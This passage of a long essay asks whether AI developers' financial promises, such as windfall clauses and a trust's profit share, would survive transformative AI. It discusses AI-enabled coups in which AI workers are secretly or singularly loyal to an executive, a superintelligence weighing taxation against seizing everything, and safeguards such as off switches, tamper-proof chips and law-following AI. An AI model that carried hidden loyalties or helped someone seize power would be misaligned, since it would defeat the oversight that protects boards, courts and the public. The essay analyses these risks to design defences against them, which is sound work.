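A chief executive who wants to break a promise needs other people to stop the payments, mislead the auditors and keep the computers running. Any of them might refuse, resign or call a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. An AI workforce could remove this check, because developers could make it "singularly loyal to institutional leaders", in the words of Forethought's summary of the paper. They could also give it secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect.

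A hard test would come if the board dismissed a chief executive who controlled a very powerful AI. Legally, the board would win, but the chief executive might ignore the vote, since an AI loyal to them could run the company without the board and perhaps defend it against the police.

We have good reason to doubt that anyone could get that far unnoticed. Developers train their models to follow written specifications, and no company would publish one that told its AI to help with a coup. A chief executive who wanted a different AI would have to replace the safety researchers with loyal and extremely competent people, then retrain the company's main models over several months without anyone alerting the government. The executive would risk prison when they could safely keep an immense fortune. The plan would also fail unless the company was far ahead of every rival and government.

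If the company's AI obeys whichever specification carries the company's digital signature, a patient chief executive could keep the signing key for innocent reasons and sign a new version on the day of the board's vote. They could also fill key posts with friends over several years and tell the rest of the staff that an emergency required unusual measures. A fortune might not satisfy someone who wanted to rule. It is also uncertain whether training on a specification would keep a much more capable AI following it in situations its trainers never foresaw.

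The sceptical view of such plots is more convincing while people still do most of the work. Suppose a plot needs ten people, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is 11 percent. If automation cuts the number to two, the chance rises to 64 percent. Colleagues influence one another, so the real difference might be smaller, but a company's staff become a weaker safeguard with every sensitive job that AI takes over. An AI trained to follow the law might refuse in some of the cases where staff would have.

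Staff who would refuse to help one person seize power might still not protect the trust. They could agree among themselves to abandon a promise to outsiders. In the running example, founders and staff own 70 percent of the developer, so they would gain about $7 billion of every $10 billion that it withheld.

### What useful people can bargain for

An old economic argument holds that a king who means to stay will leave villagers enough to plant next year's crop, while a bandit who passes through once will take everything. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this argument to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and that nobody can punish. It works even if the AI has no rivals, unlike the argument that an AI would respect property for fear of losing its own next.

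Let S be what the AI gets this year by taking everything, s what it can take in each later year once people have lost the incentive to produce, and T what it could collect every year as a tax. With a discount factor of δ, taxing pays at least as well as taking everything when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ must be at least 0.67 for taxing forever to be worth at least as much as taking everything. At 0.9, the value used in the earlier calculations, taxing forever is worth 400 and taking everything only 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might even accept a fixed limit on its share if people then produced enough extra to make up for what it gave up.

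This protects people who will produce something valuable in the future, which the trust and the investors may not. The investors have already handed over their money, and the trust never supplied anything. If the ruler could seize existing assets worth 1,000 and expected only 40 a year in tax, it would do better to take everything at once. Even the people it protects keep only as much as suits the ruler. Thompson accepts that the ruler could choose slavery, and argues that it would still have reason to keep its slaves healthy and productive.

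*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein (2026), proposes a more equal bargain in which AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, so that they have something to gain from peace. In its simplest model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000 once, while each completed trade gives both sides 3. Each side would earn 5,001 from 1,667 trades, so a side that expects trade to continue that long does better by not attacking. The result fails if both sides know when the last trade will be.

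The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if next year's gains count for only 90 percent of this year's, trading once a week is never worth more than about 1,500, compared with 5,000 from attacking. Trading once a day can be worth up to about 10,400. Peace would therefore depend on frequent or valuable trade as well as a long future.

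People would also need something that AIs want to buy. To show how the weaker side can remain useful, Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. A superhuman AI that was short of chips might hire people for the same reason. If it was short of energy instead, it might want the energy that people need to live. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of the two authors conceded that there are "no guarantees" that useful trade would last.

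Salib and Goldstein don't expect humans and AIs to be able to sign a credible treaty against attacking each other, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts that would enforce it. They rely instead on small contracts, because breaching one would not destroy the courts. A developer able to take over the courts would be in the same position as Acemoglu's ruler, and its partners would have to trust that it still wanted their business.

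### Generosity can be very cheap

A sufficiently rich developer might honour old claims because it would hardly notice the loss. Bostrom imagines one person who ends up owning 1,000 galaxies and gives away one of them, 0.1 percent of the total, to be shared among everyone now alive. With roughly 100 billion stars in the galaxy and 8 billion people, each person would receive about ten solar systems. He thinks at least one major investor in today's leading AI companies is probably generous enough to do this.

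He also gives reasons for caution. People's behaviour might change after such an upheaval, and some want to be richer than everyone else, which owning any number of galaxies wouldn't guarantee. The number of owners also matters. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of being generous, the chance of having at least one generous owner would be 97 percent with ten owners but only 30 percent with one.

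A gift also differs from a debt because the giver decides who receives it, how large it is and when it ends. The trustees would have no ground for complaint if it went to someone else. A gift of 0.1 percent of the developer's profits could save people from poverty, but once those profits were immense, the developer would owe the trust almost 20 percent of them, about 200 times as much.

### Keeping the title while the value drains away

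Owners can also lose wealth and power relative to others while everyone respects their property. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people who expect to live off their investments in an AI economy with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. In many countries they lost their dominance peacefully, becoming minor players within a century or two because factories, canals and railways grew much faster than farms.

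Landowners could have sold their land and bought railways, and today's owners could likewise buy shares in every new company. Millidge thinks this is difficult. Much of the growth in such periods happens in new firms, whose founders often start with a small loan and reinvest their profits without selling many shares. An index fund of established companies misses these firms. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, sees a similar trend among AI startups, some of which are open to sovereign investors but not to ordinary retirement savers. Anthropic's listing lets more people invest, but the company was enormously valuable by then.

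Owners also struggle to charge newcomers the full value of what they provide. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus, but had little idea what a cotton mill would earn, so the mill's owner kept much of the gain. People who lend money or chips to AI-run businesses may find it just as hard to judge what the loan is worth to the business.

Small losses like this compound. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge believes that the original owners probably capture less than half the value in practice. Even at half, their share would fall below 1 percent of the economy after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

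The calculation assumes that the original owners never regain any of their share. If the newcomers also lost 1 percent of their share to the original owners in each round, each group would eventually hold half, so taxes or wages paid to people could slow or stop the decline. A reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong also objects that the aristocracy was never a single class with one shared interest. A family that owned a coal mine could prosper while its neighbours declined.

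Millidge describes a loss of power more than a loss of comfort. An investor whose wealth grew tenfold while the economy grew a hundredfold would be much richer but would own a tenth of their former share of it. They might also have little say over what they still owned. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers could work faster and in ways no shareholder could follow.

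The trust could do worse than the investors. Suppose new AI-run companies took over much of the developer's business, and the developer's profits fell to $90 billion in a far larger economy. The developer owes the trust a share only of profits above $100 billion, so the trust would receive nothing, even though nobody had broken the promise or tried to get around it.

### Which arguments need several powers

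If one actor became stronger than everyone else combined, the only remaining reasons to expect restraint would be its patience, its need for what people produce and its kindness. All three could change if its technology or leadership changed. The table lists the conditions each argument depends on and the people it would protect best.

| Argument | Does it need several comparable powers? | Whom it protects best |
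|---|---|---|
| Fear of being next | Yes | Owners whom the powerful see as similar to themselves |
| Powerful shareholders | Yes, since they must be able to hurt the company | Other shareholders |
| Refusal by staff | Not outside the firm, but power inside it must be divided | The board, and outsiders the staff care about |
| A ruler's interest in future output | No | People who will produce something it wants |
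| Trade between humans and AIs | No, but it needs valuable trade and courts able to enforce small contracts | People with goods or labour to sell |
| Generosity | No, though more owners improve the odds | Whomever the giver chooses |

Several powers might well remain. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that rival AI companies could hold one another in check, leaving no coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. The government might also require AIs to obey it rather than the companies that built them. The essay considers it fairly likely that governments would intervene in some way like this and that ordinary democratic rules would still apply.

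Property law would then survive, but voters could still tax the largest fortunes heavily. They might be much more willing to do so once the economy no longer depended on entrepreneurs and the rich could expect to live forever. An investor could therefore lose most of the money to taxes even if the AI company obeyed the law.

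## Draft the promise so that a court can enforce it in time

As long as courts can still make a developer pay, the wording of its promise matters a great deal. The most detailed example of such a promise is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company would agree, years in advance, to give away part of any extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) explains how it might work and why a company could lawfully sign it.

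### How much a developer would owe

The clause compares a company's annual pre-tax profits with world economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above about 1 percent of that output as a windfall, and illustrate the idea with a schedule that works like income tax brackets. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level.

| Profits as a share of world output | In dollars | Share owed of profits within the bracket |
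|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $3 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total is about $371 billion, or 12 percent of its profits.

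On profits of $1.1 trillion, the developer in the running example would owe the trust $200 billion under its promise, but only $9.8 billion under this schedule.

Because the brackets grow with the world economy, the company would owe little or nothing on profits that are large only by today's standards. If AI made the world economy ten times bigger, profits of $3 trillion would be 0.25 percent of output, and the company would owe $18 billion instead of $371 billion.

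The 1 percent bracket is mainly for practice. Small early payments would show that the company accepted the contract as binding, which would make it harder for the company to deny this later. They would also give the recipients time to learn how to spend the money before the sums became very large.

### Why directors could agree to it

Delaware law, which governs many of the largest American companies, lets directors give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable. In judging what is reasonable, Delaware courts take guidance from the federal tax code, which in 2020 let companies deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of taxable income. A $371 billion payment would probably exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise as it looked on the day the directors signed it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005,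 when investors had valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that does not make the original grant excessive.

One estimate of the cost at signing is based on a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the promise would cost the company about $649 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

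The same argument is much weaker for a company close to success. If the chance of success were 10 percent and the payments began in ten years, the expected cost would be about $170 billion. Few boards could defend that as ordinary philanthropy, so a company may lose the legal freedom to make this promise just as the promise becomes important.

Signing early also helps protect the promise from shareholder lawsuits. Under Delaware law, shareholders would normally have about three years from the signing to challenge it, and later payments would not restart that period. This time limit would help the people relying on the promise, unlike the one that defeated Elon Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's original promise.

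The recipients should also do something in return, such as set up the charitable programmes. Otherwise they might have to rely on the exception for charitable pledges, which California and New York apply only if someone acted because of the pledge.

### Who should be able to sue, and for what

If everyone on earth had a separate claim, hardly anyone would find it worth suing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that an institution hold the contract, such as a fund run by experts, a trust for everyone alive, or a body that pays for humanitarian uses of AI.

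The institution's managers might neglect their duties, and usually only a state attorney general could sue them for it. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne has proposed that a charity's charter give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor and sue its managers. In the running example, this outsider could challenge trustees who agreed to raise the profit threshold from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

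The developer could owe shares instead of money. One version gives the recipient bonds that turn into shares once the company earns windfall profits. The recipient would then be a shareholder, and the directors would owe it a duty of loyalty. The contract could also use the company's market value as the trigger. Executives rarely want to push their own share price down, and the price might rise years before the profits arrived.

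A promise to pay in shares can also lose value if the developer later sells shares that rank ahead of them. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow the developer to sell such preferred shares, so that signing would not scare off investors. They also advise giving the recipient shares without votes, to avoid legal problems. Suppose the recipient held 20 percent of the ordinary shares, and the developer then sold preferred shares with a right to the first $1 trillion of each year's profits. In a year with profits of $1.1 trillion, the recipient's part would fall from $220 billion to $20 billion. A contract that pays in shares should therefore limit what can rank ahead of them.

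### Closing the exits in advance

A developer might try to earn its profits where the promise does not apply, so the contract should bind the parent company and count every subsidiary's profits, wherever earned. Delaware law would prohibit paying the money to shareholders first, because a binding clause would create a debt, and dividends can come only from what remains after a company's debts.

A sale is harder to prevent, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a company would sell its AI business to escape the clause. The sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe part of it under the clause. If the business were worth $3 trillion, selling it for less would leave the shareholders worse off than keeping it.

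That reasoning fails if the developer's shareholders also own the buyer. Suppose the developer sold the business for $100 billion to a new company they owned. The shareholders would still own everything, but the trust would have no claim on the future profits. A judge might undo the deal, but the trustees would first have to prove that the business was worth far more than $100 billion, perhaps at a time when few outsiders believed it.

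A better contract would forbid the developer from transferring its main models to anyone who had not accepted the same promise. It would also require advance notice. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis of how English courts might treat the clause, suggests a day's warning before a developer exchanges its intellectual property for shares in another company. A day may be too short for the trustees to understand the deal and persuade a judge to stop it.

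Four other terms would deal with problems that earlier promises ran into:

1. **Accounts.** A developer that took in $3 trillion and spent it all on computing for research might report no profits. The contract should say how much spending it can deduct, and let the trustees' own auditors check.
2. **Domicile.** The developer should need consent to move its headquarters, its legal home or its most valuable assets abroad. The contract should name courts that have wide reach and a good record of enforcing judgments.
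3. **Legal costs.** The developer should pay the trustees' lawyers, preferably in advance. A right to recover costs after winning is little use to trustees who run out of money first.
4. **Amendment.** OpenAI's profit cap ended because the people who could change it agreed to. O’Keefe and colleagues would let an independent body decide whether a new tax should replace the payments. A similar body could approve all amendments, provided that the developer neither funded it nor chose its members.

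### What a court would award

If the profits have arrived and a payment is overdue, the trustees can claim a known sum. Their case would be much harder if the developer broke the promise earlier, for instance by selling its best model just before the profits came in, because they would have lost only a chance of being paid.

English judges usually value a loss as of the date of the breach. They compensate only for losses that both sides could have recognised as "not unlikely" when they signed. They can award damages for a lost chance unless it was merely speculative. Suppose the trustees lost a 10 percent chance of a single $371 billion payment, worth about $37 billion. A judge who put the odds at one in a thousand would award $371 million, and one who thought the chance speculative would award nothing. The best evidence would be in the developer's confidential records.

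The directors could lawfully sign because a windfall was unlikely, but the trustees can recover damages only if it was likely enough to take seriously. The developer's lawyers could therefore quote its own board minutes against the trustees. A 1 percent chance might satisfy both tests because it is small but not fanciful. The contract could record such an estimate and let a panel of experts, named in advance, revise it. English courts seldom overturn a valuation by experts whom both sides agreed to accept.

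The trustees could instead ask the court to order performance. Judges rarely do this when money would be adequate compensation, and it probably would be if the developer had promised to pay money. English courts also refuse if the recipient gave nothing in return, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with an innocent buyer. The contract can say that both sides want performance, but that does not bind the judge. The trustees would have a better chance if the developer owed them a special class of shares that they could not buy elsewhere.

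Courts may refuse to enforce a large fixed payment for any breach, though agreeing on one might seem simpler. English courts will not enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest, and American courts similarly reject agreed damages that are unreasonable compared with the loss. A fixed charge of $1 trillion for a breach that cost the trustees $37 billion would probably fail. In England, even a clause declaring that a windfall is not speculative might count as a penalty, because it could expose the developer to huge damages.

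A developer therefore has little to lose in court by breaking the promise. If it owed $371 billion and thought the trustees had a 40 percent chance of recovering the full sum, a breach would cost it $148 billion on average, plus legal fees. Even if the trustees were certain to win, it would pay only what it already owed, plus interest and legal costs. Damages are set to compensate the victim, so they don't include the extra penalty needed to deter breaches when some go unproved.

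### Delaware or England

The choice of law affects how easily the trustees could win. The table compares the two systems.

| Question | Delaware | England |
|---|---|---|
| May directors sign? | Yes, if the promise looks reasonable at the time | Yes, unless no reasonable director could think it good for the company |
| Can the recipient enforce a pure gift? | Probably, as a charitable pledge | Yes, if the company signs a formal deed, but only for damages |
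| Must the developer act in good faith? | Yes, in every contract | Usually only if the contract says so, and judges may read the term narrowly |
| Who approves new shares for the recipient? | The board, and stockholders if the charter needs changing | Shareholders, normally by a 75 percent vote |
| Could rival firms all sign? | Probably | Yes, but a public campaign to recruit them might breach competition law |

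A duty of good faith matters because nobody can list every loophole in advance. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start, adding a general duty of good faith and then forbidding specific manoeuvres. It still advises companies elsewhere not to choose English law, and English companies to look for a better governing law. The advice to English companies applies to Google DeepMind, which is legally based in England.

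Competition law could also give a developer a way out. If the British regulator decided that the clauses restricted competition, the clauses would be void and the regulator could fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. A very profitable developer might gladly pay a single fine to be permanently free of the promise. According to the analysis, such a ruling is unlikely, but the companies could ask the regulator for an opinion before anyone signs.

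### Could the developer outspend everyone?

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, criticised the clause on different grounds in 2020. He argued that a hypothetical company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. Under the schedule above, the company would owe only about $2 trillion, so it should not spend more than that. But if the drafters had $10 million, the company could still outspend them 200,000 to one.

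Leike knew of no lawsuit nearly so unequal. In the 1990s McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two British campaigners for libel. The campaigners represented themselves, spent about £30,000 and lost. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether a legal system would withstand a search for loopholes on the scale he described.

O'Keefe replied that the contract could reduce the imbalance. It should have one or a few recipients, make the developer pay the legal fees, and borrow the standard terms on accounts and domicile from loan agreements. He thought the best option was to turn the right to payment into a security that investors could trade. Buyers would have the money and the motive to sue, as NML did when it bought Argentine bonds and pursued the government for years.

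This is a good answer to the problem of legal budgets. Each additional lawyer also helps a company less, and a trust with a plausible claim to $371 billion would attract backers. It protects less well against loopholes, because the drafters must find them all now, while the developer can look for one later with much better AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the developer in court, but the recipients would then be trusting their opponent's product for legal advice.

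### Would rival firms sign?

Sharing the winnings could make competing developers less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which each firm chooses how careful to be. Care slows a firm down and the fastest firm wins, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing.

In this model, disaster scores 0, and winning safely and keeping the prize scores 1. In one typical race between two firms, the chance of disaster is 23 percent and each firm's expected score is about 0.58. If both promise to give away the whole prize, neither gains by rushing and the risk falls to zero. Both are better off as long as they value the donated prize at more than 0.58. Firms gain more from making this promise when the race is more dangerous.

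Bova and colleagues also find that firms seldom want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead. But the leader would have a strong motive to renegotiate it and pledge less. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of avoiding disaster without a clause, and values the prize at 1 if kept and 0.7 if donated. Its expected payoff is 0.6 with no clause and 0.7 if it has pledged the whole prize. If it could cut the pledge to about half, it would still have enough reason to be careful, and its expected payoff would rise to about 0.85.

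In the model, a firm has reasons to sign and to stay in during the race, but those reasons do not extend to paying. A firm that has won safely has already benefited from the clause and would score 1 by keeping everything. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays, although they acknowledge that it might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They also suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, which would let a single firm block it.

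Companies have shown little interest in a windfall clause so far. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether one would do so by 2025, and none did. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* reuses the word "windfall" for a project to build a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

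American politicians have been more interested in shares. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI equity tax and that President Trump is exploring voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Either could give the public an asset before any windfall arrived. But the benefits would go mainly to Americans, and a government that owned part of a developer would lose money by punishing it.

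### Which rights should move first

The Windfall Clause would require the largest payments when courts may be least able to enforce them. A company that earned more than 1 percent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on earth, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. If a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming too powerful for anyone to enforce a contract against it, there is a 90 percent chance that a court could still enforce a payment due in one year, but only a 35 percent chance for a payment due in ten. The chance is probably lower for windfall payments, because a developer is likely to gain great profits and great power at the same time.

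Drafters can arrange for the trust to receive some of the value early. On the day of signing, it could receive its first shares, the right to inspect the accounts and a fund in escrow for future lawsuits. More shares could follow on fixed dates, or whenever the developer raised money, while it still needed outsiders. The rest could fall due early if the developer refused an audit, moved its main models without consent or ignored a court order. The amount due early would have to be a fair estimate of the trust's loss, or a judge might strike it out as a penalty.

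The trust should then sell some of its shares. One percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, and once the trust has put that money into other assets, the developer cannot dilute it. But if the trust sold the full one percent and the company later grew to $30 trillion, it would have given up a stake worth $300 billion, so it might sensibly sell half and keep half.

Developers will resist early transfers. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an immediate obligation costs a company more, in expectation, than one that depends on an unlikely windfall. A company can easily agree to the windfall promise, largely because it will probably never have to pay.

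Even against a developer that no longer fears the courts, a judgment would establish how much the developer owed. Banks might block the developer's payments, as they did Argentina's. The trustees could also collect later if the developer weakened or came under managers who wanted to settle. The trustees might wait a long time for payment, so the contract should specify compound interest, which the Sioux did not get. Interest would not help anyone who needed the money in the meantime.

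## Add safeguards that work without a court

A court judgment that a developer ignores may be worth something decades later, but the trustees in the running example need their money on time. Researchers have proposed several safeguards that would work without a judge, including deposits, off switches, special chips and AI that refuses illegal orders. Most of these researchers had governments or individual AI agents in mind, so the safeguards need some adjustment to fit a company.

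Five questions help in comparing these safeguards: how each one works, what it would have to withstand, who could check it, whether it exists yet, and what new danger it would create. The last question matters because anything strong enough to restrain the world's most powerful company would itself be a source of power.

### Escrow that keeps its value

An escrow deposit that deters the developer today may be too small later. In the earlier example, the $120 billion deposit was more than the developer would gain by repudiating its promise to the trust. If profits rose to $1.1 trillion, the same deposit would cover only 6 percent of what the developer would gain.

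If the developer deposited its own shares with a custodian, the deposit would gain value as the company did. The developer owes the trust 20 percent of profits above $100 billion, which is always less than 20 percent of all its profits. Its owners would therefore lose more by forfeiting a fifth of the company than by keeping the promise. But shares have value only if the company treats their holder as an owner, and a developer that could ignore a court could also ignore the custodian's shares.

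The deposit should therefore be something that the custodian physically controls and the developer still needs. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips. In their proposal, the United States would house many of its chips in a place where it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A company could do the same. Chips can also stay in escrow indefinitely because the developer keeps using them. If the deposit were money due back on a fixed date, the developer could wait until it was returned and then break its promise.

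The deposit would have to grow with the developer's computing power. Suppose the developer puts 200,000 of its 1 million chips in escrow, so that a breach would forfeit a fifth of its computing power. If it later owned 10 million chips and had not added to the deposit, it would lose only 2 percent. Older chips also become obsolete. The contract should therefore set the deposit as a share of the developer's total computing power and require regular additions. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful, though these would work only if the developer's leaders cared about them.

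The custodian would have to hold out against a much stronger developer. Patell and Guest partly answer this problem by suggesting that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach, so the developer would have to overcome the custodian at the same time as its other opponents. Auditors would need to know how many chips the developer had in total and how many were in escrow.

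Patell and Guest class this arrangement as speculative, though the physical part is ordinary because companies already run data centres abroad. The host country could also seize the chips from a developer that had kept its word, or demand favours for leaving them alone. Splitting the deposit among several countries would limit what any one of them could take.

### Shared off switches

Bostrom suggests in passing that several parties could jointly hold the power to disable critical AI hardware remotely, but does not describe a design. In an "n-out-of-m" scheme, *m* parties each hold a digital key, and any *n* of them together can disable the hardware. Bostrom had in mind foreign governments that might need protection if the United States broke its assurances.

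Suppose seven parties hold keys to the developer's main data centres, and any four can shut them down. If the developer stopped paying the trust and each keyholder had an independent 70 percent chance of acting, the chance of a shutdown would be 87 percent. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of misusing its key, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 0.3 percent. A single keyholder with the same failings would be less likely to act when the developer stopped paying and more likely to cause an unjustified shutdown.

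The advantage disappears if the keyholders depend on the developer. If each had only a 40 percent chance of acting, the chance of a shutdown would fall to 29 percent, compared with 40 percent for a single keyholder. The keys should therefore go to parties that need nothing from the developer or that each need something different.

Making punishment the default may help. Under a 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, United Nations sanctions would return by a set deadline after a complaint of serious non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest cite this as a precedent for automatic penalties. A similar mechanism would turn off the developer's hardware unless the keyholders renewed their permission every few months. A nervous keyholder might find it easier to delay a signature than to order a shutdown. But a false alarm could then be disastrous,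 and a powerful developer could exploit any procedure for cancelling the penalty.

The condition for using the switch should also be simple. Patell and Guest compare a limit that lets a weapon fire only after an enemy attack with one that stops it from working outside a set area. Applying the first requires a judgement about a confusing situation, while applying the second requires only the weapon's location. Keyholders could likewise agree quickly on whether $10 billion had reached the trust's account by a certain date, but might argue for years about whether the developer had acted in good faith.

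Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, place off switches at the strong end of a range of ways to share the wealth from AGI. At the weak end, rich owners choose whether to give money away. With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, but people influence the underlying wealth only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares, with a shareholder's rights. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. At the strong end, each citizen also owns valuable equipment fitted with a device that lets them direct it, shut it down or destroy it.

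Trammell and Ho compare such a switch to a strike. Workers can halt production by staying at home, which may be one reason why democracy and the welfare state flourished after industrialisation. If robots did all the work, people would need another way to halt production. Trammell and Ho also give the opposing argument that rich countries already support many people whose labour is not considered valuable. This is close to Patel's argument about taxpayers, and it also assumes a legal system that can enforce the law against the richest.

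The trustees could likewise ask for shares instead of cash, or for ownership of a fifth of the developer's data centres. They would lease these data centres back to the developer and could switch them off if it stopped paying rent.

Governments already fit nuclear weapons with locks that stop individual officers from launching them without authorisation, but these locks don't restrain the state that owns the weapons. Switches on AI hardware would have to restrain the owner, and someone independent would have to test them regularly. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would create immense risks.

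### Chips that enforce rules

A chip could also check by itself whether a rule is being followed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases, each with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Interfering with the case would wipe the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports, and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could prove that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules by refusing to run forbidden computations. The chip's owner, a group of states or some other party could set those rules.

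Such hardware is well suited to enforcing promises about AI itself, like Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause training. A limit built into the chips would have stayed in force until whoever set the rules agreed to change it, and the rule-setter could have been someone other than Anthropic's board.

A promise of money is harder to enforce this way, because a chip has no information about a company's profits. But the chip could require a licence that expires. If an independent panel renewed the licence every three months, and only after the trust had received its payment, the developer would have to keep paying to run its largest computations.

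The cases would have to resist tampering even by governments. Petrie and colleagues want published designs, monitored factories, and experts from rival countries who take sample chips apart to check them against the designs. A state able to make chips, or a developer with its own supply chain, could still leave the arrangement gradually by producing chips without the device.

In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states would keep to such an agreement if a defector has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that follows, developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. By a rough calculation, these figures are close to the limit. If the agreement is worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about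 1.01. If victory were worth ten times as much as the agreement, defecting would be worth 6.75. To deter defection, the hardware would then have to make victory very unlikely.

The full design is still some way off. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought very secure cases and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described the devices as conceptual. Patell and Guest repeated the estimate of several years in February 2026. Simpler versions that combine the encryption features of existing chips with seals, sensors and cameras could arrive sooner.

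A worldwide system for controlling computation could also become a tool of oppression. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by requiring several major states to approve every rule. Another option is chips that report what they do but never block anything. Such chips would give nobody a new power to coerce, but someone would have to act on the reports.

### AI that obeys the law over its owner

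*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owner and obey the law only when breaking it would get the owner into trouble. Henchmen would not restrain a developer with decisive capability, because no one could enforce the law against that developer.

The law already builds obedience into companies in a similar way. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duties. Cotra would require AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The companies would also need internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

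How much a law-following AI would help the trust depends on which laws it follows. *Law-Following AI* prioritizes central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and leaves open which other laws the AI should follow. Breaking a contract is usually not a crime, so the AI might help the developer withhold $10 billion and then fight the lawsuit. It might refuse only if the developer wanted to defy a court order to pay.

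In a stronger version, the developer would write the promise into the specification it trains its AI to follow. Patell and Guest suggest including respect for other countries' sovereignty in this way. Neither version would stop the developer from escaping the promise lawfully. If the trustees accepted a worse deal under pressure, or the legislature cancelled the debt, a law-abiding AI could still help carry out the change.

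The AI would also need a way to decide doubtful cases. *Law-Following AI* considers having it predict how a court would rule, while ignoring the possibility of bribing or intimidating the judge. If judges were already afraid of the developer, the AI would have to work out how an independent court would rule.

The approach has three technical problems:

1. **Reliability.** Developers already instruct their agents to follow the law, but *Law-Following AI* accepts that current training methods give no strong guarantee that they will.
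2. **Retraining.** Someone with full access to a model can change its behaviour later. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking the version in use, and Patell and Guest add that outsiders would also need to be confident that no secret model existed.
3. **Successor models.** AI helps to build the next generation of AI, which might not inherit the commitment. If each generation had a 90 percent chance of passing it on intact, the chance that it survived seven generations would be 48 percent.

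An AI could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same commitment. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult, and risky if it worked. Developers may need to change an AI's goals after a mistake, and someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles permanently.

They also consider a stricter foreclosure guarantee, under which developers would build AI without the dangerous capabilities. But these capabilities may come with general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. The AI might also invent other technologies that gave its owner great power. A complete guarantee might therefore rule out much useful research.

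*Law-Following AI* argues most strongly for requiring AI to follow the law when it exercises government power, and is uncertain what to require of private firms. It suggests testing agents before governments deploy them, treating the official acts of untested agents as void, and designing chips that run only certified agents. If police and courts came to rely on a developer's AI, these tests would also matter to the developer's creditors, since police and courts would be useless to them if the AI obeyed the developer over the law.

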